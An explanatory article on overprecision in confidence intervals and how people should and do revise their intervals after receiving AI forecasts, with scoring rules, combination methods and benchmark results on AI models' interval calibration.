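# How people revise their own confidence intervals after receiving AI uncertainty estimates

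## Intervals, overprecision and the advice experiment

Professional forecasters often state an uncertain number as a range, and many can now see an AI system's range before they commit to their own. Suppose an analyst at an energy company is forecasting the price of a barrel of oil at the end of next quarter, and is 90% sure it will be between $60 and $80. An AI system gives a 90% range of $66 to $90. After seeing this, the analyst settles on $63 to $82.

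The new range sits a little higher than the old one and is a dollar narrower. It is hard to say whether it should have become narrower. The AI system's range was wider than the analyst's and reached well above it, which could be a reason for more doubt. But the two ranges overlap a good deal, and two forecasts usually contain more information than one, which could justify a narrower range. Researchers studying this kind of revision have to work out the right change and then observe what people do. Direct observations are scarce, since most advice experiments record a revised best guess or confidence rating but not a revised range.

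### The terms

An interval is a range, given by a lower and an upper bound, that a person or system believes contains the true value with a stated probability. That probability is the interval's nominal level (90% for the analyst), and the distance between the bounds is its width. A single interval cannot show whether its nominal level was justified, because the price will land either inside or outside it. Over many intervals, one can calculate the hit rate, or coverage, which is the share that contained the true value. A forecaster whose 90% intervals have a hit rate of 90% is well calibrated, and one whose 90% intervals contain the true value half the time is overprecise, meaning that the intervals are too narrow for what the forecaster knows.

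The word "overprecision" comes from Moore and Healy, who in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008) separated it from two other errors that psychologists had called overconfidence: overestimating one's own performance and wrongly ranking oneself above other people. Those two errors can reverse depending on the task. For instance, people tend to underestimate their scores on easy quizzes and to rank themselves too low on hard ones. Overprecision did not reverse in the studies Moore and Healy reviewed, although its size changed with how the question was asked.

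Anyone can raise their hit rate by giving very wide intervals, so researchers also look at width. They sometimes use the interval score, a single penalty for both width and misses.

Statisticians use "confidence interval" in a different sense. Their 95% interval for a fixed parameter, such as a population average, comes from a procedure that captures the parameter in 95% of repeated samples. Jerzy Neyman, who invented the method, refused to assign a probability between 0 and 1 to any one finished interval containing the parameter. *Confidence as Forecast* (Lee, 2026) argues that one can still treat the 95% as a forecast that the finished interval contains it. The analyst's interval is a statement of belief from the start, and psychologists call it a subjective confidence interval, a credible interval or a prediction interval almost interchangeably.

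### How overprecise people are before any advice

In most studies, people's confidence intervals are very overprecise. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) reports that 90% intervals typically contain the true value about 50% of the time, with most earlier results between 30% and 60%. It also describes a large American manufacturer that asked its marketing staff for a range of likely sales so that it could size a new factory. The range was too narrow, and the factory could not meet the demand.

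McKenzie and colleagues tested whether experts give better intervals than novices by asking the same 40 questions of 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals. Half the questions were about the university and half about the IT industry, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. Participants gave 90% intervals and read beforehand that they should expect about four misses in 40. On questions whose answers were percentages, experts' intervals contained the truth 44% of the time and novices' 41%, a difference too small to be reliable. On questions about quantities, the figures were 43% and 36%.

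Experts did know more, and the midpoints of their intervals lay closer to the truth on both sets of questions. On the percentage questions this would have raised their hit rate, but they also gave narrower intervals, and the two effects roughly cancelled. On the quantity questions their intervals were no narrower, and their hit rate was a few points higher. A company that hires experts for their calibration therefore gains little of it, although it does get intervals that are better centred and sometimes narrower. People seem not to realise this. When McKenzie and colleagues asked another 136 students to guess the results for the percentage questions, the students expected experts to have a hit rate of about 75%.

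The intervals may be so narrow partly because people want to be informative. A house price estimate of $480,000 to $520,000 is more useful than one of $200,000 to $800,000, and many people would probably still prefer it if the house sold for $525,000, just outside the range. Feedback also encourages narrow intervals, as McKenzie and colleagues point out, following earlier work by Yaniv and Dean Foster. Anyone can see immediately how wide an interval is, but checking whether the person who gave it is calibrated requires collecting many intervals and waiting for the answers.

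Hit rates could be low even if intervals were not too narrow on average. If widths vary haphazardly from question to question, the intervals that are too narrow lose more hits than the ones that are too wide gain. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman, in a 2004 paper also titled *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, separated this effect from narrowness and found that narrowness was the main cause of low hit rates. Some sets of intervals had only 40% of the width they needed. If errors follow a bell curve, a 90% interval cut to 40% of its proper width will contain the truth about 49% of the time, which is fairly close to the usual hit rates.

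Soll and Klayman later studied why people's intervals are too narrow. In *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023) asked people about quantities that vary from case to case, such as the daily commute of a randomly chosen full-time worker in Philadelphia. A good answer has to allow both for the variation in commutes and for the person's uncertainty about how commutes are distributed. Across three experiments, people's answers were spread out about as much as the real values, which would be right only if they knew the true distribution. They were aware that they didn't know it, but failed to add the extra spread this called for. Decades earlier, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa had documented the same problem and pleaded with their subjects to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!", that is, to move the ends of their ranges further out, and to admit what they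 did not know. If Soll and colleagues are right, people already recognize their ignorance, so reminding them that they might be wrong should do little to widen their intervals.

Most of these experiments use trivia or general knowledge. Professional forecasters are a better comparison for the analyst because they work on one subject for years and see the outcomes, and their results are more mixed. The Philadelphia Fed's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters asks economists to divide 100% among ranges of possible growth and inflation. In *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed compared the forecasters' squared errors with the variances implied by their answers between 1982 and 2022. For forecasts one to two years ahead, the squared errors were two to four times the implied variances, so the forecasters' standard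 deviations were too small by a factor of roughly 1.4 to 2. For horizons under a year, the forecasters were, if anything, slightly too cautious. The long-range result is firmer for growth than for inflation, because the inflation estimates are too imprecise to rule out good calibration at any horizon.

Another analysis covered 16,559 forecasts from the same survey, going back to 1968, and its results look worse. *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (The Irish Times, 2024) reports that the economists were on average 53% confident and right 23% of the time. Overprecision is the normal starting point, but its size depends on the task and the horizon, so an experimenter has to measure it before giving AI advice to know whether the advice made it better or worse.

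### The judge-advisor experiment

Psychologists study advice with judge-advisor experiments, in which a person (the judge) answers a question, sees someone else's answer, and answers again. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) reports a typical version with 30 students in Israel and 15 questions about the dates of historical events.

In the first phase, the students typed a best estimate for each date and low and high bounds that should contain the true date with 95% probability. In the second phase, they saw each question again with their own earlier estimate and an advisor's estimate, which the computer had drawn at random from 50 answers given by other students. They then typed a final best estimate. The students did not learn the correct dates during the experiment. Each final estimate with better than average accuracy earned a small bonus, which gave them a reason to use the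 advice well.

The standard measure of how much the advice counted is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

One of Yaniv's sample questions asks when the Suez Canal opened. A student first answers 1905, and the advisor answers 1830. If the student then revises the answer to 1885, the weight on the advice is (1885 − 1905) / (1830 − 1905) = 20/75, or about 0.27. The weight is 0 if the student ignores the advice and 1 if the student adopts it outright.

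The mean weight on advice in Yaniv's experiment was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged below 0.5. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting. It usually reduces accuracy, because two independent estimates often err in different directions and averaging them cancels part of the error. The canal opened in 1869, so the student who moves to 1885 is still 16 years off, while the midpoint between the student's first answer and the advisor's is off by less than two. Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they can recall the reasons for their own opinion but cannot see the advisor's reasons. Consistent with this, students who knew more discounted the advice more heavily.

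Later experiments have mostly found the same thing in a milder form. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found a mean weight of 0.39. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. It is less clear whether people can tell good advice from bad without such a description, since Bailey and colleagues could code the actual accuracy of the advice for only about a third of their results. With neutrally described advisors, people moved 35% of the way on questions that had a definite factual answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, a group that includes stock forecasts. Figures from trivia experiments may therefore understate how far a forecaster will move.

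A small experiment with AI advice suggests the same. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants moved their forecasts about 65% of the way towards the recommendation of an "enterprise" AI system and 55% of the way towards that of a "personal" one. The margins of error are wide (42% to 79% for the enterprise system), and the figure for the personal AI drops to 41% when the weight on advice is calculated differently. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that people discount AI advice as heavily as Yaniv's students discounted one another's. Moving halfway is the right benchmark when the two estimates are independent and equally good, but a judge whose advisor is clearly better should move further.

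The average also hides how individuals behave. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (2026), analysed more than 100,000 responses from 49 judge-advisor studies and sorted them into declining the advice, adopting it, and compromising. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies people declined more often than they compromised. Full adoption was fairly rare. A mean of 0.39 can thus occur even when hardly anyone moved 39% of the way towards the advice. Researchers also usually record a move away from the advice as zero, the same as no reaction.

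### When the estimate stays and the certainty moves

The formula also leaves out how sure a person is, because it measures only how far the estimate moved toward the advice. The midpoint of the oil analyst's range went from $70 to $72.50, and the midpoint of the AI system's range was $78, which gives a weight of advice of 0.31. A final range of $55 to $90, nearly twice as wide, would have given the same weight. Yaniv's students gave bounds before they saw the advice but only a best estimate afterwards, so his experiment cannot show whether their intervals changed.

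The students' intervals may well have changed, even for those who kept their first answer. Suppose the AI system's best estimate had been $70, the same as the analyst's. The analyst would have no reason to change the estimate, and the formula would be undefined because its denominator would be zero. But agreement from an independent source is evidence, and it could justify a narrower range around $70. If the AI system instead agreed on $70 but gave a range of $40 to $100 and mentioned a risk the analyst had overlooked, it might be sensible to keep the estimate and widen the range.

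Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, observed the first of these reactions in the laboratory. They asked 27 students to estimate 60 flight distances between European capitals and to rate their confidence from 1 to 7, before and after advice. The computer generated the advice by shifting each student's own estimate up or down by between 5% and 75%. When the advice was closest, students kept their original number in about 80% of cases, and their confidence rose. This rise shrank as the advice got further from the student's estimate and disappeared at a distance of around 35% to 40%. A second experiment, on the calories in various foods, showed the same pattern.

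A seven-point confidence rating cannot be converted into an interval width in kilometres, but the result does establish that advice with zero weight can still change how certain people are. The students believed that the advice came from a strong performer in an earlier study, whose agreement would be a fair reason for confidence. But the computer had generated the advice from the students' own answers, so the agreement gave them no information about the distance. An AI system that has seen a forecaster's number before offering its own could produce the same uninformative agreement.

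### What an AI system's uncertainty looks like

The advisor in most judge-advisor experiments supplies a bare number. An AI system can attach its uncertainty to that number in several ways:

- an interval, such as $66 to $90 at 90% (in *QuantSightBench* (2026), a test of language models' numerical forecasts, the models had to give intervals at 80%, 90% and 95%);
- a probability for one event, such as a 70% chance that oil ends the quarter above $75;
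- a full distribution, for example a probability for every $5 bracket, much like the answers in the Survey of Professional Forecasters;
- a verbal hedge, such as "probably in the high seventies, though supply news could change that".

Full distributions, single probabilities and verbal hedges differ in how much information they give someone who has to redraw an interval. A forecaster can turn a full distribution into a 90% interval by cutting 5% off each end, then compare its width with that of their own interval. A single probability is much less informative. A 70% chance of a price above $75 is compatible with a 90% range of $70 to $85 or one of $50 to $120. A verbal hedge has no nominal level, so the forecaster has to guess the range behind it, and nobody can compute its hit rate afterwards.

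## How to score an interval and what counts as a correct revision

Very wide ranges guarantee a high hit rate, and a rate of exactly 90% is almost as easy to get. Judged only by hit rate, a forecaster would be perfectly calibrated after giving nine uselessly wide ranges, such as $0 to $1,000 for a barrel of oil, and one that is sure to miss, such as $1 to $2.

The hit rate is also noisy. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives 30 intervals at 90%. The expected number of hits is 27, and the standard error of the hit rate is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 30), or about 5.5 percentage points. This forecaster has a 7% chance of scoring 80% or lower. An overprecise forecaster with a long-run hit rate of 80% has a 12% chance of scoring 90% or higher and looking well calibrated. Reducing the standard error to one percentage point takes 900 intervals.

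Even these figures hold only if one miss does not make another more likely. A war could push ten energy prices out of their ranges at once, so 30 forecasts for the same quarter contain less information than 30 spread over several years. Thirty intervals are enough to detect the severe overprecision common in trivia experiments, but too few to show whether AI advice raised someone's hit rate from 80% to 85%.

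### The interval score

The interval score deals with the very wide ranges by charging for width, and it also takes account of how far an interval missed:

interval score = width + (2/α) × distance missed

Here α is the probability assigned to values outside the interval, so it is 0.10 for a 90% interval, and each unit of distance between the interval and the true value adds 20 to the score. The distance is zero if the interval contains the true value. Lower scores are better.

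Suppose two 90% intervals for the same quantity run from 98 to 122 and from 87 to 133. If the true value is 125, the narrow interval misses by 3 and scores 24 + 20 × 3 = 84, while the wide one contains the value and scores its width, 46. If the true value is 115, both intervals contain it and they score 24 and 46. The better interval therefore depends on the outcome, so a fair comparison needs the average score over many questions.

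Because of the factor 2/α, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the interval they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster is considering raising the upper bound of a 90% interval by one unit. This always adds 1 to the width, and it saves 20 whenever the true value lies beyond the new bound, so it is worth doing if the forecaster thinks the chance of that is more than 1 in 20. The best upper bound is therefore the value that the forecaster thinks has a 5% chance of being exceeded. By the same reasoning, the best lower bound is the value that the forecaster thinks the true value has a 5% chance of falling below. A forecaster who reached 90% coverage by giving nine enormous ranges and one absurd one would score very badly, because the score penalizes both width and misses.

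Forecasting competitions, including the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, have used the score widely. *FinBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems' financial forecasts, applies it to 80% intervals, with a penalty of 10 for each unit by which the outcome falls outside the interval. It describes the two parts of the score as penalties for "cowardice" and "recklessness".

An experimenter who pays people by the interval score should ask for a lower bound with a 5% chance of being too high and an upper bound with a 5% chance of being too low. Many different ranges can have a 90% chance of containing the true value, and for a lopsided quantity, such as a start-up's future sales, the shortest of them does not leave 5% on each side. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, proved that in practically relevant settings no scoring rule makes it optimal to report the shortest interval. A rule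 also cannot reward people for giving just any interval with 90% coverage. For a symmetric bell curve, the shortest interval does leave 5% on each side.

The score is in the same units as the quantity being estimated, so if an experimenter averages scores for oil prices in dollars and populations in millions, the question with the largest numbers can dominate the average. Rescaling each question before averaging avoids this.

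### One disagreement, several correct answers

A score can show afterwards whether a revision helped. Working out the correct revision beforehand is harder, because it depends on facts about the two forecasters that cannot be read from their intervals.

Suppose a person gives a 90% interval of 84 to 116 for some quantity, and an AI system gives 104 to 136. Both intervals come from normal distributions (bell curves) with a standard deviation of 10, the person's centred on 100 and the AI's on 120. The bounds of each interval are 1.645 standard deviations from its centre, rounded to the nearest whole number. The person has no other information about the quantity.

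In the simplest case, both widths are correct, so each forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 10, and the two forecasters' errors are independent. The best estimate is then the midpoint, 110. Averaging two independent errors halves their variance, from 100 to 50, so the standard deviation falls to about 7.1. The new interval is 98 to 122, more than a quarter narrower than either original.

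The person should become more certain even though the two forecasts disagree. The calculation takes the two standard deviations as known, so it would give the same width if the forecasts had matched exactly. A gap of 20 is unremarkable, because two such forecasters would differ by at least that much about 16% of the time. If the gap were 60, the person should stop taking the standard deviations as known, because honest forecasters with independent errors would differ by that much on fewer than one in 10,000 questions.

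**Shared errors.** The person's errors and the AI system's errors are often not independent. The two may have relied on the same news reports, and neither could have foreseen certain events. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the midpoint's error is 100 × (1 + ρ)/2. A correlation of 0.5 gives a variance of 75 and an interval of 96 to 124, so the person should still narrow the interval, but by less than if the errors were independent.

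Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, measured this correlation for people and OpenAI's GPT-5 models. It was 0.963 on ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions, and 0.216 for predictions of effect sizes in 43 social science survey experiments. In the example, the first correlation gives an interval of 94 to 126, and the second gives 97 to 123.

The lower figure is probably the better guide to numerical estimates. The ForecastBench forecasts are probabilities, and their errors are measured as distances from an outcome of 0 or 1. Human and model errors therefore both depend heavily on the same outcome, which raises their correlation. The human forecasts were also very poor, with a mean squared error of 0.514, when answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would give 0.25. Still, both correlations were positive, and they usually stayed positive when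 prompts were designed to make the models think differently from people. Asking for contrarian reasoning had the largest effect, lowering the ForecastBench correlation to 0.498.

Byun and Wilder's main result is that people who do not know how accurate an AI system is can use it in a way that is sure to reduce their expected squared error, if its errors are negatively correlated with their own and its estimates have at least some minimum relationship to the truth. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only when the AI is informative enough, and the person's own judgment noisy enough, to make up for the correlation.

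**Rival assumptions.** The person might instead believe that one forecast is right and the other is wrong, without knowing which. For example, the AI system's forecast may be based on a strike continuing, and the person's on it ending. The appropriate new belief is then an equal mixture of the two distributions, which statisticians call a linear pool. Its variance is the average of the two variances plus the variance of the two centres, or 100 + 100 = 200. The 90% interval is 87 to 133, much wider than either original.

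A mixture is a poor choice if both forecasters are well calibrated and each knows something useful. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) cites a 2004 proof by Stephen Hora that mixing two different calibrated forecasts always gives an uncalibrated one. Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, showed that the mixture is underconfident, and that this underconfidence grows as the forecasts disagree more. For example, if two forecasters make independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 and report that uncertainty accurately, the mixture's variance would average 150 over many questions, while the squared error of its centre would average only 50.

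The extra width can be useful when forecasters are overprecise. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, Hora also found that mixing overconfident forecasts can improve calibration. But the mixture may remain overconfident if the forecasters are too alike. A person and an AI system that make the same mistakes would get little extra width from mixing their forecasts.

**Averaged bounds.** A simpler method is to average the two lower bounds and the two upper bounds, which gives 94 to 126, the same width as before. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) explains when each method makes sense. Mixing suits forecasts that describe alternative possible futures, because their disagreement is real uncertainty that the result should keep. If the forecasts are instead noisy versions of a single correct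 distribution, averaging the bounds makes more sense because the disagreement is noise that should cancel out.

Krüger also proved that averaged bounds are not calibrated in general either. With honest, independent errors they are too wide, though less so than the mixture. They can also be much too narrow. *Combining Forecasts (Part 2)*, a forecasting course text, warns about intervals that do not overlap. For example, averaging 84–116 with 184–216 gives 134–166, a range both forecasters considered very unlikely.

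**Overprecise forecasters.** The examples so far have mostly assumed that stated widths match the forecasters' actual errors, but people's intervals are often too narrow. Suppose that both forecasters' errors really have a standard deviation of 20. Their intervals are then half as wide as they should be and contain the truth about 59% of the time, which is fairly typical for people. If the errors are independent, the midpoint has a standard deviation of about 14.1, and the correct interval is again 87 to 133. If only the person is overprecise and the AI system's standard deviation really is 10, the person should move 80% of the way to the AI's estimate and give 101 to 131. Choosing between these answers requires evidence on how well calibrated the AI's intervals are.

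| What is true of the two forecasts | New 90% interval | Width (originally 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest widths, independent errors | 98–122 | 24 |
| Honest widths, errors correlated at 0.5 | 96–124 | 28 |
| Noisy versions of one distribution (average the bounds) | 94–126 | 32 |
| One right and one wrong, equally likely (mixture) | 87–133 | 46 |
| Both standard deviations really 20, independent errors | 87–133 | 46 |
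| Only the person's standard deviation really 20, independent errors | 101–131 | 30 |

Either narrowing or widening an interval after AI advice can be correct, depending on how accurate the person and the AI are and how far they share errors. Without knowing this, a researcher cannot call narrowing overconfidence or assume that widening shows healthy caution.

The interval score, where lower is better, measures the penalty for a wrong assumption. If the widths are accurate and the errors independent, 98–122 scores about 29 on average and 87–133 scores 46. If both standard deviations are actually 20, the averages are about 86 and 58. Wrongly choosing the narrow interval therefore adds 28 points to the average score, and wrongly choosing the wide one adds 17. Someone who thinks the two cases are equally likely should prefer the wider of these two intervals.

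The score can also improve while a person stays about as overprecise. In the case where both standard deviations are really 20, the person's first interval, 84–116, has an average score of about 128 and a hit rate of 58%. Moving to 98–122 cuts the score to 86 because the new centre is more accurate, but the hit rate is still about 60%. Researchers therefore need to report hit rates and widths alongside the score, or readers may mistake a gain in accuracy for a gain in calibration.

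### Moving both bounds by the same fraction

A natural way to revise an interval is to treat each bound as an estimate and move it part of the way towards the AI system's bound. If the person moves both by the same fraction w, then:

new lower bound = (1 − w) × own lower bound + w × AI's lower bound

new upper bound = (1 − w) × own upper bound + w × AI's upper bound

Subtracting the first line from the second gives:

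new width = (1 − w) × own width + w × AI's width

For any w between 0 and 1, the new width is a weighted average of the two original widths, so it lies between them. If the original widths are equal, as in the running example, the new width is the same as theirs for every w. Averaging the bounds is the special case where w is one half.

Someone who revises this way can never give an interval narrower than both originals, even when two independent forecasters agree and extra certainty is justified, or wider than both, even when the forecasts conflict so badly that at least one must be wrong. The distance between the forecasts affects the new interval's position but not its width.

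For the other answers in the table, the person moves each bound a different fraction of the way to the AI's. To get from 84–116 to 98–122, they move the lower bound 70% of the way and the upper bound 30%. To get to 87–133, they move the lower bound 15% and the upper bound 85%. The weight of advice is 0.5 for both revisions, but an experimenter can tell them apart by recording how far people move each bound.

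Averaging bounds also does little for people who were overprecise to begin with. Park and Budescu (2015), in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, tested several rules for combining intervals from earlier experiments. In one dataset, 33 traders at a German bank and 62 students of banking and finance gave 90% intervals. Individually, their hit rate was 33% on general knowledge questions and 22% on questions about economics and finance. Averaging the bounds in groups of up to 64 people raised the hit rate only slowly, and it never came close to 90%.

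Enveloping, which takes the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound in each group, raised hit rates to 100% but made the intervals too wide to be useful. In the running example, it would give 84 to 136. Park and Budescu got better results by taking the lower quartile of the lower bounds and the upper quartile of the upper bounds. In a second dataset, of 80% intervals, groups of eight reached a hit rate of 81.5% with this quartile rule. But the rule needs at least four intervals, so one person with one AI forecast cannot use it.

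No single rule for combining intervals is likely to work everywhere. *Combining interval forecasts* compared simple rules in simulations and on professionals' forecasts, and found that the best rule varied with how overconfident the forecasters were and how much their forecasts depended on one another.

### Whether narrow intervals are a mistake

People's intervals may be so narrow partly because people want to be informative, and some researchers think this also justifies the narrowness. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, treat an interval as a message to a decision maker, who will accept some error to get a narrower range. In one of their earlier experiments, people compared two estimates of the number of United Nations member countries in 1987, 140–150 and 50–300. Although the experimenters told them the correct answer was 159, 90% preferred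 140–150.

The interval score, on which lower is better, partly supports preferring the near miss. If both estimates were 90% intervals, 140–150 would score 10 + 20 × 9 = 190, and 50–300 would score 250. If they were 95% intervals, each unit of a miss would add 40 instead of 20, so 140–150 would score 370 and the wide estimate would do better with 250. So preferring the near miss is reasonable unless the intervals are supposed to be nearly certain to contain the true value.

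In their 1997 experiments, Yaniv and Foster gave 42 general knowledge questions to three groups of about 44 people. One group answered at a level of detail that felt comfortable for casual conversation, such as a decade or a century. Another gave 95% intervals, and the third gave a best guess with a margin of error. The 95% group's intervals were not significantly wider than the others', and they contained the correct answer only 43% of the time. People asked for a 95% interval seem to have mostly given the sort of range they would use in casual conversation.

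To reach a hit rate of 95%, the best-calibrated person in that group would have had to make every interval 5 times as wide, and the median person 17 times. Widening a guess of 200 to 260 million for the US population by a factor of 5 gives 80 to 380 million, and a factor of 17 makes the lower bound negative. Yaniv and Foster conclude that calibrated intervals would often be too coarse to be informative.

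These factors probably exaggerate the problem, though, because they stretch every interval equally until the intervals cover all but the worst two or three misses out of 42. A person who knew which subjects they were unfamiliar with could widen those intervals a great deal and leave the rest nearly alone. People did have some of this knowledge, since those who gave 95% intervals tended to give wider ones when their errors were larger, with an average correlation of 0.76. Their intervals were a useful guide to the likely size of an error, even though the 95% label was badly wrong.

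Some philosophers have developed the argument into a theory of guessing, which also explains why the wording of the question matters. A narrow answer to "What range is it in?" rules out more possibilities than a wide one, so people feel some pressure to be specific. If the question is "What number are you 95% sure it is above?", a higher number is no more informative than a lower one, and the pressure disappears. In one experiment with 80% intervals, the truth fell inside 39% of the intervals when people gave a range and 57% when they gave the two bounds as separate answers. In another, people who had just given ten 90% intervals estimated that only about six contained the truth. On this view, they were never 90% confident in their intervals, which were guesses that balanced accuracy against informativeness.

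This plausibly explains why people give narrow intervals, but it is a weaker defence of doing so when someone has asked for 90% intervals. A company might have a second analyst check any forecast whose 90% interval includes a price at which it would lose money. If the intervals contain the truth only half the time, the company will skip many checks it meant to make. People who understand the request and are paid for 90% intervals should provide them.

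Defenders of narrow intervals can answer that most experiments did not pay people in a way that made honest intervals their best choice. Paying for hits encourages huge ranges, and paying for a hit rate near 90% encourages people to give nine wide ranges and one absurd one. The interval score avoids both problems, at least for people who want to maximise their average payment. It also sets a fixed trade-off between width and misses. At 90%, narrowing an interval by one unit offsets a 5% chance of missing by one unit more. A forecaster whose client wants something narrower can offer a 50% interval and label it as one.

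## How well AI systems' own intervals are calibrated

A person who adopts an AI system's interval also adopts its hit rate. Suppose the system's 90% intervals contain the truth only 75% of the time. If its errors follow a bell curve, the intervals would have to be 43% wider to reach 90%, and the oil forecast of $66 to $90 should have been about $61 to $95. An analyst who copies the narrower range, or treats it as a reason to narrow their own, becomes more certain than the evidence justifies. Rules that give more weight to the more certain forecaster will give this system too much weight. The analyst may still do better with the system's interval than with their own, since people's intervals are usually even more overprecise.

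### Intervals that language models write out

The simplest way to get an interval from a language model is to ask for one. The model writes two numbers, but nothing in that process makes the interval's width depend on the size of the model's past errors.

*QuantSightBench* tested 11 models this way on 1,000 questions generated from news articles, such as how large the silver market's supply deficit would be in 2025. The answers came out between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. In the main test, each model could search about 320,000 news articles before giving a 90% interval. The prompt called the model "a calibrated forecasting assistant".

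No model reached a 90% hit rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was last at 61.5%. With 1,000 questions, the standard errors are under two percentage points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the shortfall. Hit rates for true forecasts could be even lower, because some of the questions may have been easier than real forecasts. One asked for the death toll of the Air India crash of June 2025, which news reports had largely settled by August.

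Intervals were least reliable for large quantities. Most models had hit rates above 80% when the answer was between 1 and 10, and below 65% when it was over 100,000. The hit rate also fell from about 86% on questions where the model searched once to 65% where it searched five times. The extra searching probably didn't cause the drop, since models search longer when a question is hard. But a long search still gives users some reason to trust the interval less.

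All the models gave wider intervals when their estimates were further off, though some did so much more consistently than others. Part of this pattern may arise because *QuantSightBench* divided both the width and the error by the true answer, so a small true answer makes both ratios large. The large drop in hit rate on hard questions shows that the models did not widen their intervals enough on them.

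More reasoning helped some models. In a version of the test that gave models background information instead of a search tool, increasing Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning effort from low to high raised its hit rate from 65% to 73%. The hit rates of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro rose by two or three points, and GPT-5.1's fell slightly.

The requested confidence level also mattered. Three models gave intervals at 80%, 90% and 95%. They widened their intervals for the higher levels, but not enough, so their hit rates fell further short of the requested level. When the prompt mentioned no level, GPT-5.4's hit rate fell from 75% to 68% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 74% to 67%. Someone who asks a chatbot for "a likely range" will therefore probably get a narrower one than someone who asks for a 90% interval.

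Some newer models have done much better on a different task. In *RehearsalBench*, Siddiqui and Perera (2026) asked ten language models to forecast the effect of a particular change at a bank's call centre, such as cutting two staff or adding an AI voice agent. The 14 banks were fictional, and a simulator built on historical call records supplied the true effects. The leading forecasters' 80% intervals contained the true effect 80% to 100% of the time, so they were, if anything, too wide. GPT-6 Astra headed this group. The 80% intervals from Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash often contained the true effect only 11% to 50% of the time.

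Wide intervals were sensible here because every model overstated some of the effects, and an interval centred far from the true value has to be wide to contain it. For example, the models predicted that a voice agent would increase repeat calls by about five times the true amount.

Siddiqui and Perera also asked 12 models to forecast 33 real organisational changes, disguised so that the models would not recognise the outcomes. Models with higher hit rates in the simulation tended to have higher hit rates on the real changes, with a correlation of 0.78. This suggests that a model's record on similar questions is a useful guide to how far to trust its next interval.

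But good calibration on one kind of task may not carry over to another. *Argo-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on company data, using models that include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. In one set of forecasts, the models' 80% intervals contained the outcome 44.7% of the time, compared with 66% for the 80% intervals of a simple forecast of no change. The outcomes were apparently hard to predict, but the simple forecast's intervals reflected this better than the agents' did. On a harder variant of the benchmark's payroll forecasts, by contrast, 46 of 47 intervals contained the outcome, and the median interval was nearly three times as wide as the one in the finance department's plan.

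### Intervals computed from data

An AI agent that can run code can analyse a dataset and report the resulting interval instead of guessing the bounds. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested 12 models on this kind of work. Each problem came with a story, such as farmers deciding whether to irrigate, and many came with simulated data from which the agent had to estimate the effect of one thing on another. The researchers knew the true effect because they had generated the data.

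Every model's 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time. The hit rate was 39% across 2,231 intervals, and 46% for GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models on the rest of the test. Most of these intervals came from an exam designed to be hard, in which the agents often had only noisy measurements of important variables. The hit rate was 56% on a more realistic exam and 79% on problems with cleanly measured data.

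Leban and colleagues also found that in 72.5% of the cases where the interval missed the true effect, the estimate was acceptably close to it but the interval was too narrow. A typical interval in this group would have had to be 2.7 times as wide to contain the true effect. In another 27.3%, the estimate was too far off, and the typical interval would have had to be about seven times as wide.

This split, however, depends on a generous definition of "close". Leban and colleagues counted an estimate as close if its error was at most 25% of one plus the size of the true effect, which is very lenient when effects are small. In one problem, the true effect was −0.121, and Claude Fable 5.1 estimated about −0.017, with an interval of −0.048 to 0.013. The estimate missed most of the effect, but its error by this measure was only 9%, so the case counts as a problem of width. The share of misses caused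 by width alone is probably lower than 72.5%.

The same problem shows how a standard calculation can produce an overprecise interval. Nearly all the failed analyses used either a textbook formula or a bootstrap, which repeats the estimate on many random resamples of the data. Both methods measure how much the estimate would vary with a different sample, but they do not account for a bias that affects every sample. Here, the noisy measurements had biased the estimated effect towards zero. Successful analyses mostly used the same methods, but on the noisier data their intervals tended to be wider.

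Another option is to run the AI system several times and use the spread of its answers, which can reveal instability that a single run would not. In a problem with a true effect of 0.42, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 estimated 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 on three runs. But repeated runs cannot reveal an error they all share. In the problem with the effect of −0.121, all eight leading models missed the true value on every run, with nearly the same estimate each time.

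AI weather systems use a similar method, producing a set of forecasts for the same day and taking the range from their spread. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) found that most of these ranges contained the actual weather less often than they should, while a few were too wide.

Models trained specifically to forecast series of numbers can output interval bounds directly, and some are well calibrated. The hit rates of *$t_0$* (2026), for example, were about two percentage points below their nominal levels. *TinyCast* (2026), a much smaller model, had a hit rate of 68% for its 80% intervals.

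### Setting the width from past errors

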